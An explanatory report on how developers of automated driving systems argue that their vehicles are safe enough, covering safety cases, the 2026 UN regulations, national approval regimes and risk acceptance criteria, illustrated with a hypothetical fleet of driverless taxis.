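# Safety arguments for automated driving systems: how a developer shows that a vehicle is safe enough

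## What a developer has to argue

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can drive a vehicle with no person watching the road, at least within set conditions. Driverless taxis use such systems. Before an ADS carries passengers on public roads, its developer has to give people outside the company convincing reasons to believe that it is safe enough.

### The system and its limits

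Engineers call the job of driving the dynamic driving task. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, signalling, planning manoeuvres, and watching and reacting to the surroundings. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time.

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a 2021 standard from ISO and SAE International better known as SAE J3016, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5 by who does which part of that task. At Level 1 a feature handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. A human does the rest of the driving and supervises the feature. A person using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver even if they stop watching the road. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and the term ADS applies only from Level 3, where the system performs the entire task.

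A Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over when something goes wrong. If it comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle in a motorway traffic jam, it alerts that person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime. A Level 4 system has to handle the problem by itself. After a serious failure in a city centre, a driverless car might switch on its hazard lights, pull over, park and summon help. The standard's name for that stable, stopped state is a minimal risk condition. A Level 5 system can do the same without being limited to set conditions.

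Those conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and kinds of traffic for which the developer designed the system. An ODD may be limited to motorway traffic jams, for example, or to a single neighbourhood in good weather. A developer who states a level and an ODD makes a promise to the public about what the feature can do, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* puts it, and needs a safety argument to support it.

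The example service in this report is a hypothetical fleet of 500 driverless Level 4 taxis that one company runs in one city, and it illustrates the scale involved. Each taxi covers 100,000 km a year at an average speed of 25 km/h, which takes about eleven hours of driving a day. Together, the taxis drive 50 million km and spend 2 million hours on the road every year.

### Why passing tests does not settle it

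Much of car safety regulation relies on fixed tests. A laboratory crashes a car into a barrier at a set speed, measures the forces on the dummies inside, and passes or fails the car. This is a good way to test a crash structure, because the barrier test is fairly representative of the crashes that matter, and a human driver handles everything in traffic that the test leaves out.

This is harder to do for driving behaviour. Even a single situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, can vary in at least six ways: the speed of the car, the speed of the pedestrian, the distance between them, the light, the grip of the road and the width of the gap. Ten values for each give a million variants. Testing all of them on a track, at one minute each, would take almost two years of running day and night. Simulation is far faster, but it only covers situations that somebody has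 thought to describe.

The example service would still encounter the other situations. A private motorist who drives 15,000 km a year would encounter a situation that occurs once in a million kilometres about once in 67 years. The fleet would encounter it about once a week, and if all 500 cars run the same software, they all share its weaknesses.

It is also unclear what the tests should count as correct. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) describes autonomous systems as working in contexts that are complex, changing or only partly observable, towards goals that people can state only in part. In its example, a human driving from York to London decides on the way how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist or when to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down van, and nobody has to specify this beforehand. With an ADS, those decisions pass to a machine that lacks the human's grasp of the context,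 which the article considers the most basic difficulty in assuring such systems.

Most of this does not apply to driver assistance, because the driver is still there. If the camera for a Level 1 lane-keeping feature fails and can no longer detect the lane markings, the feature switches itself off and the driver steers. Nobody in the example service's cars can do that, so the system has to handle whatever the developer's tests missed. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) therefore describes safety assurance as substantially more complex for an ADS than for proven driver assistance, and concludes that developers need a coherent argument for how their evidence contributes to safety. Test results are still a large part of that evidence, but they cannot establish that good performance in the tests means acceptable behaviour in traffic the tests did not cover.

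### What "safe" means here

No vehicle is free of risk, so the automotive industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, the industry's main standard on faults in electrical and electronic systems, a risk is unreasonable when it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards.

The definition therefore requires a judgement. An engineer can estimate how many people the example service will injure in a year, but someone still has to decide whether that many injuries are acceptable. Suppose the taxis injured fewer people overall than the human drivers they replaced, but more cyclists. People could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether that risk is unreasonable, depending on how much weight they give to the cyclists, who never chose to take part.

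The terms that regulators use around the definition are also open to interpretation. Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, ask how anyone can argue the absence of unreasonable risk without an exact interpretation of which accidents are "reasonably foreseeable", "preventable" or "tolerable". A developer cannot look up these interpretations, so it has to propose and defend its own. It also has to state the condition under which it will consider the remaining risk acceptable. Engineers call this condition an acceptance criterion, and it may or may not contain a number.

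Harm can come from three sources, each with its own standard. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a radar that stops working or an error in the braking software. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (for "safety of the intended functionality"), covers foreseeable misuse and situations that the system's design can't handle well enough even though nothing has broken. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks, such as tampering with the vehicle's software or communications.

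Open-ended traffic weakens the SOTIF part of the safety argument most. A triggering condition is a circumstance that makes a fault-free system behave dangerously, such as low sun that blinds a camera or an odd road marking that the software mistakes for a lane edge. An engineer looking for faults can start from a list of components, but there is no comparable list of what a street might contain. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) attribute much of the uncertainty in safety assurance to this open context, and single out SOTIF risks in automated driving as a case where that uncertainty is particularly marked.

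### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as test results, road data, design documents and records of how the company worked. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose the developer of the example service claims that its taxis avoid pedestrians who step out from between parked cars whenever a careful driver could have avoided them. Its evidence is 10,000 simulated encounters without an avoidable collision. This shows very little unless the developer can also give reasons to believe that the simulated pedestrians move like those in the city, that the simulated cameras perform about as poorly in the rain as real ones, that the sample includes the hard cases, and that the software in the simulator is the software in the cars. Each of these is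 a further claim that needs its own support. Simon Burton, writing as director of vehicle systems safety at the supplier Bosch, noted that standards for demonstrating the safety of automated driving were still in development, and that developers would therefore need additional arguments to explain how their evidence supports their claims.

A safety argument divides a large claim into smaller ones. MISRA, a consortium that writes guidelines for safety-related vehicle electronics and software, does this in *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024). The paper begins with the claim that everyone involved has taken all appropriate measures to keep a personal transport service from harming people. This claim covers only intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, by the intended people, in the intended environments. MISRA then divides it by party into three claims, for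 the vehicle, the people inside it, and the road network and its supporting services.

MISRA warns that, with any such division, all three smaller claims can hold while the large one fails. The parts may interact in ways that nobody foresaw, or one organisation may rely on a false assumption about another. For example, the taxi company might assume that the city repaints worn lane markings within a month, and the city might not know that anyone depends on this. According to MISRA, no single organisation is responsible for checking that such assumptions fit together, and MISRA does not expect this to change. It suggests that each organisation write down the significant assumptions it makes about the others.

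A safety case is the full documented set of claims, arguments and evidence for a stated use. Published definitions differ in emphasis. ISO 26262 requires an argument that the safety requirements for a piece of equipment are complete, and that evidence from its development shows the equipment meets them. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) requires a compelling, comprehensible and valid argument that a given system satisfies its safety goals in a given environment. Judging by the York-to-London example alone, I think the second wording suits an ADS better, because open traffic makes "complete" requirements hard to obtain.

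Safety cases are older than automated cars. British nuclear sites have long needed them, and operators of offshore oil and gas installations in British waters have had to submit them since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. Cieslik and colleagues also cite Britain's railway safety case regulations and British defence standard 00-55 as precedents. In these fields the operator or supplier explains why its own installation or equipment is safe, whereas a checklist would show only that it had followed general rules. The approach transfers imperfectly to cars because an oil platform is a bounded site with trained staff, while the example service's taxis share the street with children, delivery riders and lost drivers.

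### Agreement on what to examine, and less on how to argue

In a paper for a workshop at the 2022 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, Cieslik and colleagues write that there is mature consensus on what to audit and assess before an ADS goes on public roads. They found no agreement on a definitive method or set of metrics for concluding from that material that the system is safe enough. Groups had proposed frameworks for this and were trying them out, but these were still proofs of concept.

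The study came out of MASA, a two-year Austrian project that began in 2021 at the research company Virtual Vehicle in Graz, with the engineering firm AVL as industrial partner. MASA aimed to understand and improve the methods and calculations developers use to test an ADS and argue for its safety. In the first phase, the team reviewed regulations, standards, research projects and proposed safety metrics, and sorted triggering conditions into five groups: the environment, the road infrastructure, interference with communications and the like, other road users, and the behaviour of the automated vehicle. In the next phase, the team planned to quantify selected conditions and demonstrate them in AVL's tools. They expected this to be difficult because existing crash, traffic and weather records were not collected for this purpose and triggering conditions depend on one another.

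The team organised its review around three senses of "safety" from *Safe enough* (Blumenthal, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2020), a study that Uber's self-driving unit requested from RAND, an American research institute. Safety can be a process, as when a company follows recognised standards and manages its risks systematically. It can be a measurement, such as crashes per million kilometres. Or it can be a threshold that the system has to reach.

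These work best in combination. Blumenthal's slides on how to communicate such findings pair each measurement or process with a threshold. One example is a fatal crash rate lower than the average human driver's, and another is a safety case that demonstrates compliance with standards and so shows the technology to be as safe as possible. A third is a hard-braking rate below one per million miles. The example service drives about 31 million miles a year, so it would have to brake hard fewer than 31 times a year, or about once per taxi every sixteen years. That is surely too strict for city traffic, and the figure is best read as illustrating the form of such a statement. It also shows how much the conclusion depends on the threshold, which cannot be derived from the measurement itself.

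Cieslik and colleagues found the gap widest in this area. They concluded that nobody had presented a fully suitable set of metrics for arguing the safety of an ADS across its functions, uses and ODDs. A manufacturer could choose the practices that best fitted its safety case, but would still depend on the approval authority's opinion of whether the result complied. In 2020, two of the RAND authors also saw no clear agreement on how to measure safety meaningfully (*Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, Issues in Science and Technology).

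The other half of the distinction, that there is a mature consensus on what to audit, has less support. Cieslik and colleagues cite a UN working group's audit document and a draft European regulation, both from 2022, so they mainly describe agreement among the officials who write approval rules. Some of the openness about how to argue was deliberate. The UN group on safety requirements had decided not to prescribe manoeuvres or values, which leaves developers to argue that their own choices are safe. It did so because more than one behaviour can be safe and because its members did not want to hold back a young technology.

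Since 2022, the consensus on what to examine has become part of UN Regulation No. 185, adopted in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

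## What an auditor asks to see

The agreement that Cieslik and colleagues found in 2022 came largely from the work of two UN groups. Both reported to GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles within the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), where governments negotiate common vehicle rules. FRAV (Functional Requirements for Automated Vehicles) worked out what an ADS should be able to do, and VMAD (Validation Method for Automated Driving) worked out how an authority could check it.

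### From guidelines to regulations

VMAD's main product was the New Assessment/Test Method, or NATM. It combines several kinds of checking because each misses different problems. To assess how a car handles a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, an assessor would start with a catalogue of scenarios that describes the situation and its variants. Simulation can run thousands of those variants. A track test shows whether the real car brakes as the simulated one did, and a drive on public roads exposes the car to unscripted traffic. An audit covers the company's processes and documents, and monitoring after release can catch some problems the other checks missed.

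In March 2022 each group submitted a paper to the World Forum. According to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, the chair of GRVA described both papers as guidelines suitable for countries under either of the two main UN vehicle agreements. Neither paper was binding. By June VMAD's method had reached its second version, but the requirements text was still a draft, as the title of GlobalAutoRegs' *Working draft Guidelines and Recommendations concerning Safety Requirements for Automated Driving Systems* (2022) indicates.

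A single set of guidelines on requirements, assessments and test methods followed in 2024. By July, delegates were turning the guidelines into legal provisions, using a working table of drafts and comments that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) describes. The drafting group had co-chairs from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and held 35 meetings in two years, mostly online.

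On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which have the same technical requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties that voted for the GTR, including the United States, China, the European Union and Russia. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

There are two texts because there are two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries approve vehicles against UN Regulations before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 Agreement creates no approvals, and it also includes the United States and China, which are outside the 1958 Agreement. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a GTR obliges a country to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law. If the country decides it can't, it must give the World Forum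 its reasons in writing.

Regulation No. 185 has a firmer legal effect, but the June vote did not complete its adoption. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A country can still opt out by giving notice that it disagrees with the regulation or does not intend to apply it from that date.

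Under mutual recognition, countries rely heavily on the first authority to approve a system. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also applied to those that merely receive an approval from elsewhere. The British representative answered that they applied only to the authority granting it, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If that authority reviews a safety case carelessly, other countries may therefore admit the vehicle without having had to show that their own authorities could review it any better.

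### Auditing the company

Each of the two regulations has one part on how the ADS must behave, another on what the manufacturer must do and document, and a third on how an authority or assessor checks both. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, reviewed much of the January 2026 draft of the GTR clause by clause for NHTSA. It supported ratifying the text but objected to much of it, so its comments are a useful guide to what the clauses would require of a company. The drafting group described the amendments it accepted between January and May as minor.

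An auditor first examines the safety management system (SMS), the processes, roles and culture through which a company finds and controls risk. UN News reports that the SMS has to cover the full life cycle of the ADS, and the draft extends it to the supply chain. If the supplier of a sensor for the example service changed its firmware, the developer would need a way to learn of the change and check whether its safety claims still held. The Alliance replies that manufacturers often can't see far beyond their direct suppliers, some of whom are outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

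Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs describes what the authority, or a technical service acting for it, would look for in a company's safety policy. In the policy, the company should set out its principles and objectives, recognise the risks of its work, describe who is responsible for what, give evidence of its commitment and explain how it involves staff in a safety culture. An auditor can confirm most of this from documents, but it is much harder to find out whether an engineer who wanted to stop a release would dare to say so.

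Some of the proposed edits make the audit easier to pass. One drops the word "effective" from an earlier draft's phrase "the existence of effective communication channels". The stated reason was to streamline the text. Another edit replaces a sentence about actively developing competence through structured training with a reference to the existence and upkeep of training plans, which would be easier for a company to satisfy if its staff had not read the plan.

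The Alliance objects to relying on process at all, because regulating a company's processes "does not itself establish a safety performance floor". A well-organised company can still build a system that drives badly. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation that commented on the same draft, thinks the SMS is needed because software and operating areas change after approval, so claims that were true at launch can go out of date. These positions are compatible, because an SMS audit provides little evidence about how the example service's current software handles cyclists, but rather more about whether the company would notice if next month's version handled them worse.

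### Reading the safety case

The draft divides the safety case into a description of the system, a safety concept and an argument. The description includes the ODD. In a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, asked for the guidance to mention dependencies between the ODD's attributes and their values. The example service might be able to drive at 50 km/h and in heavy rain, but not both at once. An assessor could not see that limit from separate lists of speeds and weather.

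The safety concept explains how the design deals with hazards. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the safety argument must consist of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. Two overarching standards require the automated driving system to be "free from unreasonable safety risks" and to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".

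Two of the more specific requirements are that the "driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions" and that the ADS "shall comply with traffic rules". The Alliance considers the first unachievable as written, because a sensor can be blocked, other people do unpredictable things and a car needs distance to stop. That objection seems too broad when somebody else causes the crash, since the clause covers only collisions caused by the system's own driving. But the Alliance is right that the clause, unlike the standard of unreasonable risk, makes no allowance for rare failures.

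The Alliance also complains that the draft mixes two different arguments, one that the system is safe and one that it complies with the regulation. A taxi that crosses a solid line to get around a broken-down van may break a traffic rule but reduce the danger to everybody nearby. A taxi could also satisfy every specific clause and still injure too many people in a situation that no clause describes. When a developer files a single document for both purposes, the developer and the reviewer both have to keep the two arguments separate.

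The draft calls for an independent review before the safety case reaches the authority. It does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need or who is responsible if an approved system turns out to be unsafe. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation, as ISO 26262 does. A type approval authority then carries out the official assessment under the UN Regulation, while under the GTR a designated assessor may do it.

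### Checking the tests

The manufacturer's evidence may come from simulation, a test track and public roads, and the assessor has to decide how much to trust each. For simulation, the draft's requirements even cover the qualifications of individual people who work on the tools. The Alliance would rather have assessors judge the simulator's output than the staff's credentials. That is reasonable where a company can compare the output with track tests. It helps less with situations that are too dangerous or too rare to reproduce, because the assessor then has little evidence besides how carefully people built the model.

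Several proposals from the European Commission in spring 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, deal with what makes a set of tests representative. If the public will use a system, the company should not test it only on its own engineers. A manufacturer can assess test coverage by operating environment, system competency, scenario type and traffic rule, but according to a footnote, none of these is enough alone. A laboratory may follow ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, without being accredited under it.

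The authority can then run its own tests to confirm what the manufacturer has reported. In the draft GTR these confirmatory tests are "at the option of the Contracting Party", so some countries may run none. The Commission proposed that assessors choose scenarios based on the system, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. They could test inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it, and could run some of the tests in simulation. SAE International proposed that if a collision occurred during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause. If the ADS had contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval how it had dealt with the problem.

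Confirmatory tests can expose a false claim but can't establish a low accident rate. Suppose an assessor stages 100 encounters with a pedestrian stepping out, chosen at random from those the example service would face, and the taxi avoids a collision in all of them. A system that fails in 3% of such encounters would still pass all 100 about one time in twenty. If each of the 500 taxis met such a pedestrian once a month, a 3% failure rate would mean 180 collisions a year. The assessor would need either far more tests or good reasons to trust the manufacturer's evidence. The safety case has to supply those reasons.

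The manufacturer must also have a system for monitoring its vehicles after approval and for reporting serious occurrences and broader trends to the authority.

### What the rules leave to judgement

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the two regulations rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, similarly describes the draft global technical regulation as emphasizing the safety case rather than a single performance metric.

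The regulations expect "sufficient" testing of how a system falls back to a safe state when it can't continue. An early version of the guidance referred to numbers of users and to statistical methods for judging sample size. The Commission's April 2026 proposal removed both and instead encouraged manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and how they justified the overall number. One company could argue for 50 tests and another for 5,000, and the assessor would have to judge each explanation.

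This freedom makes sense because a motorway lorry and a city taxi need different tests. But the Alliance warns that without a benchmark for how many scenarios are enough, manufacturers face an endless test space. Consumer Reports, usually on the other side of arguments about car regulation, also wants objective criteria for the comparison with a human driver, so that NHTSA can assess compliance when questions arise. Its December 2024 survey found 59% of American adults strongly in favour of a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% somewhat in favour. The UN texts rely less on a set driving test than on the manufacturer defending its safety case under questioning.

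The Alliance asserts that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft expects, but it has an interest in lighter review and offers no survey of authorities to support this. The missing procedures are a more concrete problem. The Alliance notes that the draft gives no timetable for the review, no procedure for disagreements and no appeal. If an assessor rejects a safety case, the developer will want to know which step of the argument failed and how to repair it.

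### Guidance without new duties

GRVA prepared a guidance and interpretation document to help authorities read the regulations in the same way. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the version of 13 November 2026 covers the whole process, from definitions and applications to test environments, the structure of a safety case and monitoring after release. It also advises on how to provide evidence for the requirements. According to an earlier draft, the document was meant to explain the requirements and give examples without adding obligations.

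The safety case proposals that fed into the document would mostly have the manufacturer explain its choices, including how the parts of its ODD depend on each other and why it considers its scenarios adequate. Manufacturers would also explain how they apply the idea of the competent and careful driver. They could combine several approaches, and no single approach would be "presumed better". This should make safety cases easier to compare, since reviewers will find the same kinds of explanation in each, but it does not set a standard for when an explanation is good enough.

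In November the World Forum had the document only as an informal paper. GRVA asked for an official version to be submitted for possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Some countries had wanted it sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. On this schedule, Regulation No. 185 will enter into force about two months before its guidance is official, so the first approval authorities to receive an application may have to work from a draft.

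### Requirements without checks

The list of what to examine is also less settled than the votes suggest. In a paper for an October 2026 meeting in Sydney, the United Kingdom compared the requirements in Regulation No. 185 with the section on assessing them. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, some requirements have no corresponding assessment provision and vice versa, and some of the wording differs in ways that cause problems. The United Kingdom asks whether to keep the assessment section as it is, align it, simplify it, merge it into the other sections or remove it.

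A requirement without an assessment provision binds the manufacturer, but authorities may check it in different ways or not at all. An assessment provision without a requirement could be worse for a developer, who might fail on a point that the regulation doesn't require. These gaps may exist partly because FRAV wrote down what a system must do while VMAD worked on how to test it.

Other open questions directly affect services like the example fleet. A second British paper proposes common categories for remote support and raises the possibility of requirements for what an ADS does when expected support does not arrive. Operators of driverless taxis that consult a control room would need to settle this before a network outage cuts off that support. A third paper, written with Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, considers approving an ADS separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then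 avoid a fresh assessment for each model that uses its system, but it might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could become unclear which of them is legally responsible. MISRA raises a similar concern about organisations that rely on each other's unstated assumptions.

Even the definition of "other road users" is under review. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would oblige an ADS to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting. The drafting group's mandate now runs for three more years, and the plan for that period on GlobalAutoRegs includes at least two rounds of amendments.

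### Who judges in each country

A UN text leaves open when someone outside the company first reads the safety case. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that type approval puts most of the burden of proof before sale, in the tests, inspections and files that an authority examines. Under self-certification, the burden falls after sale, when the regulator searches reports on vehicles in use for signs of safety problems.

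| | Who judges | Is a safety case required? | Standard, and any number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority, before sale | In substance: documents showing no unreasonable risk, and an SMS | No unreasonable risk, with an indicative fatality rate | Regulation of 2022; consolidated version of March 2026 |
| Great Britain | The Secretary of State, before a vehicle counts as self-driving | Depends on regulations under the Act | At least the safety of careful and competent human drivers; no number in the Act | Act of 2024 |
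| United States | The manufacturer, with NHTSA investigating afterwards | Planned topic of voluntary federal guidance | No unreasonable risk, with no figure attached | Guidance docket open until July 2027 |
| China | The government, before sale | The draft GTR, on which the standard builds, requires one | More detailed provisions than the GTR | Applies to new types from July 2027 |

The EU had a working regime before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how to approve the ADS of a fully automated vehicle. Of the four regimes in the table, only this one includes a figure for deaths, and the figure is indicative.

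Great Britain approves a vehicle separately from deciding whether it can drive itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State decides whether it can drive itself in light of a statement of safety principles, which the Act ties to the safety of careful and competent human drivers. A company must also take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. In *UN automated driving regulation*, a commentary from the law firm Shoosmiths, Gardner (2026) expects the new UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads by providing a uniform approach to safety and approval.

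China published GB 44721, its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told GRVA in January that the standard built on the draft GTR and added detail. For instance, if the person in a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, the system must be able to change lanes to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

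The United States voted for the GTR, but the regulation does not fit easily into any US procedure. Federal safety standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to certify its own compliance, and NHTSA wrote in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist". Two proposed amendments for automated vehicles, still pending in July 2026, would change the existing standards on transmission controls and brakes but would not address how well the vehicle drives.

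American commenters disagree most sharply over who should read the safety case. The Alliance describes review before release as a type-approval mechanism that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the infrastructure to run, and prefers document audits combined with enforcement on the road. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases would become "unreviewed self-attestations" under that approach, and wants the agency or an independent expert to evaluate them. The Alliance's legal objection carries weight unless the statute changes, but it does not answer the worry about self-attestation, because an audit after release may find a bad argument only once passengers have relied on it.

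A safety case is most useful to a reviewer when it records the developer's doubts, but a developer who expects plaintiffs to use those doubts in court has a reason to leave them out. The Alliance wants legal protection so that plaintiffs in American courts cannot use a company's internal safety analyses as admissions.

For now, NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 to collect comments on possible chapters, including ones on the SMS, the safety case and driverless deployment. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 unless the agency extends it. NHTSA plans to publish drafts one chapter at a time.

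## Choosing a threshold for "safe enough"

A developer can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable until it has said what "acceptable" means. The draft UN regulation sets no numerical performance requirement, as Sidley notes. The European Commission has manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria. Manufacturers must take account of any available accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art.

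Developers can choose from several established criteria, and the same fleet can pass one and fail another. The older criteria come from factories and railways, and the newer ones compare the system with a human driver.

### Criteria from factories and railways

British safety regulators expect companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates British workplaces, also suggests treating a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

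Suppose an extra sensor would cost the example service £1,000 per taxi per year, or £500,000 for the fleet, and would prevent one death every ten years. The company would pay £5 million per death prevented. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor costs two and a half times its benefit, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate. Applying ALARP also means comparing the system only with a safer version of itself. If further improvements were very expensive, a fleet could satisfy ALARP while being more dangerous than the human-driven taxis it replaced.

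In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen compare ALARP with the absence of unreasonable risk, the usual criterion in the US and the EU. They find the two more similar in practice than they appear. Under both, regulators mostly ask whether a company could or should have reduced a particular risk further, and pay less attention to the overall rate of harm.

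The French railway principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall") requires a new transport system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. A worse result in one respect is acceptable if a better result elsewhere makes up for it. For a driverless taxi, it is hard to decide what counts as the existing system. If half the passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, which is much safer per passenger-kilometre than a car, the service could be safer than taxis with human drivers and still increase the number of people hurt.

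Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the lowest death rate of any age group. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts this at 2 in 10,000 a year, for children aged about 5 to 15 in developed countries. A new technical system is allowed to add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, because each person may encounter as many as twenty such systems.

In a city of a million people, that limit would permit ten deaths a year if the risk fell evenly on everyone. This is far too lax for 500 taxis, since human drivers covering the same distance would probably cause less than one death a year. But a commuter who spent 300 hours a year in the taxis would reach the limit at one passenger death per 30 million hours. If every taxi always carried one passenger, that would be one passenger death in the fleet every fifteen years, which is fairly strict. MEM limits the risk to an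 individual, so it works better as a check on the risk to the most exposed people than as a target for a whole fleet.

### Positive risk balance

In 2017 an ethics commission convened by the German transport ministry proposed a criterion specifically for automated driving. Under its rule 2, which Koopman and Widen quote, licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks. Under rule 3, risks the technology cannot avoid may be acceptable as long as the balance is positive. The German car industry in particular has adopted this criterion as its guide.

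GAMAB would allow a system that is only as safe as human drivers, while the commission's wording requires it to be safer. The EU regulation is closer to GAMAB. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Under that definition, a system exactly as dangerous as human driving would not pose an unreasonable risk.

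A positive risk balance is easy to explain, and it ties the threshold to a risk that people already live with. But the developer has to know the risk of human driving in comparable conditions, which national statistics seldom give directly.

### What one death per ten million hours means

In a footnote to the EU regulation, the European Commission suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per ten million hours, "could be considered" for bringing comparable services to market. It based this figure on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that this leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

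The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left this figure and the definition of unreasonable risk unchanged. It added a much stricter requirement for automated valet parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h, where the vehicle must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that are in its path, crossing that path or cutting in.

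The example service operates for 2 million hours a year, so the footnote's figure would allow it 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years. At an average of 25 km/h, this is 4 deaths per billion kilometres. For human drivers, Koopman and Widen cite one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million miles in the UK, both from around 2022. The American rate has since fallen to 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, by NHTSA's estimate.

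| Rate | Deaths per billion km | Deaths a year over the example service's 50 million km |
|---|---|---|
| EU indicative figure, at 25 km/h | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| UK human drivers, around 2022 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| US human drivers, around 2022 | 8.4 | 0.42 |
| US human drivers, 2024 | 7.5 | 0.37 |

Per kilometre, a fleet that just met the EU figure would be about twice as safe as the average American driver, but about a quarter more dangerous than the average British one. The British comparison reverses when measured per hour. If British traffic averages 50 km/h, its drivers cause about 1.6 deaths per ten million hours, so the EU figure of one looks stricter than British driving. An hourly limit also allows a slow city service more deaths per kilometre than a motorway service. The developer of a city taxi service could also lower its rate by counting the hours that taxis spend waiting for customers.

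The choice of road matters more. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, according to state figures that Koopman and Widen cite. If the human rate for the example service's streets could be anywhere from 2 to 10 deaths per billion kilometres, the baseline would range from 0.1 to 0.5 deaths a year. A service that caused 0.2 deaths a year, the EU figure, could then be anywhere from twice as dangerous as human driving to less than half as dangerous.

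The developer also has to decide which human drivers to count. Suppose impaired drivers account for 30% of deaths but only 2% of the distance driven. Leaving them out would lower the 2022 American baseline for this fleet from 0.42 to 0.30 deaths a year. Excluding them may be the right policy, but the driverless taxis will replace some of those drivers, so a comparison with the lower baseline would make the taxis' effect on road deaths look worse than it is.

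The vehicles differ too, because an average American car is about twelve years old and has fewer safety features than a new automated one. Koopman and Widen describe an imaginary automated fleet that has 10% fewer deaths than human drivers only because all its cars have automatic emergency braking. A human would drive the same car more safely than the computer does. They call this a risk subsidy. Their nearest real evidence is Noah Goodall's analysis of a driver-assistance feature. After adjustment, early adopters crashed an estimated 11% more often with the feature on than off, although the cars reportedly still did much better than the national fleet.

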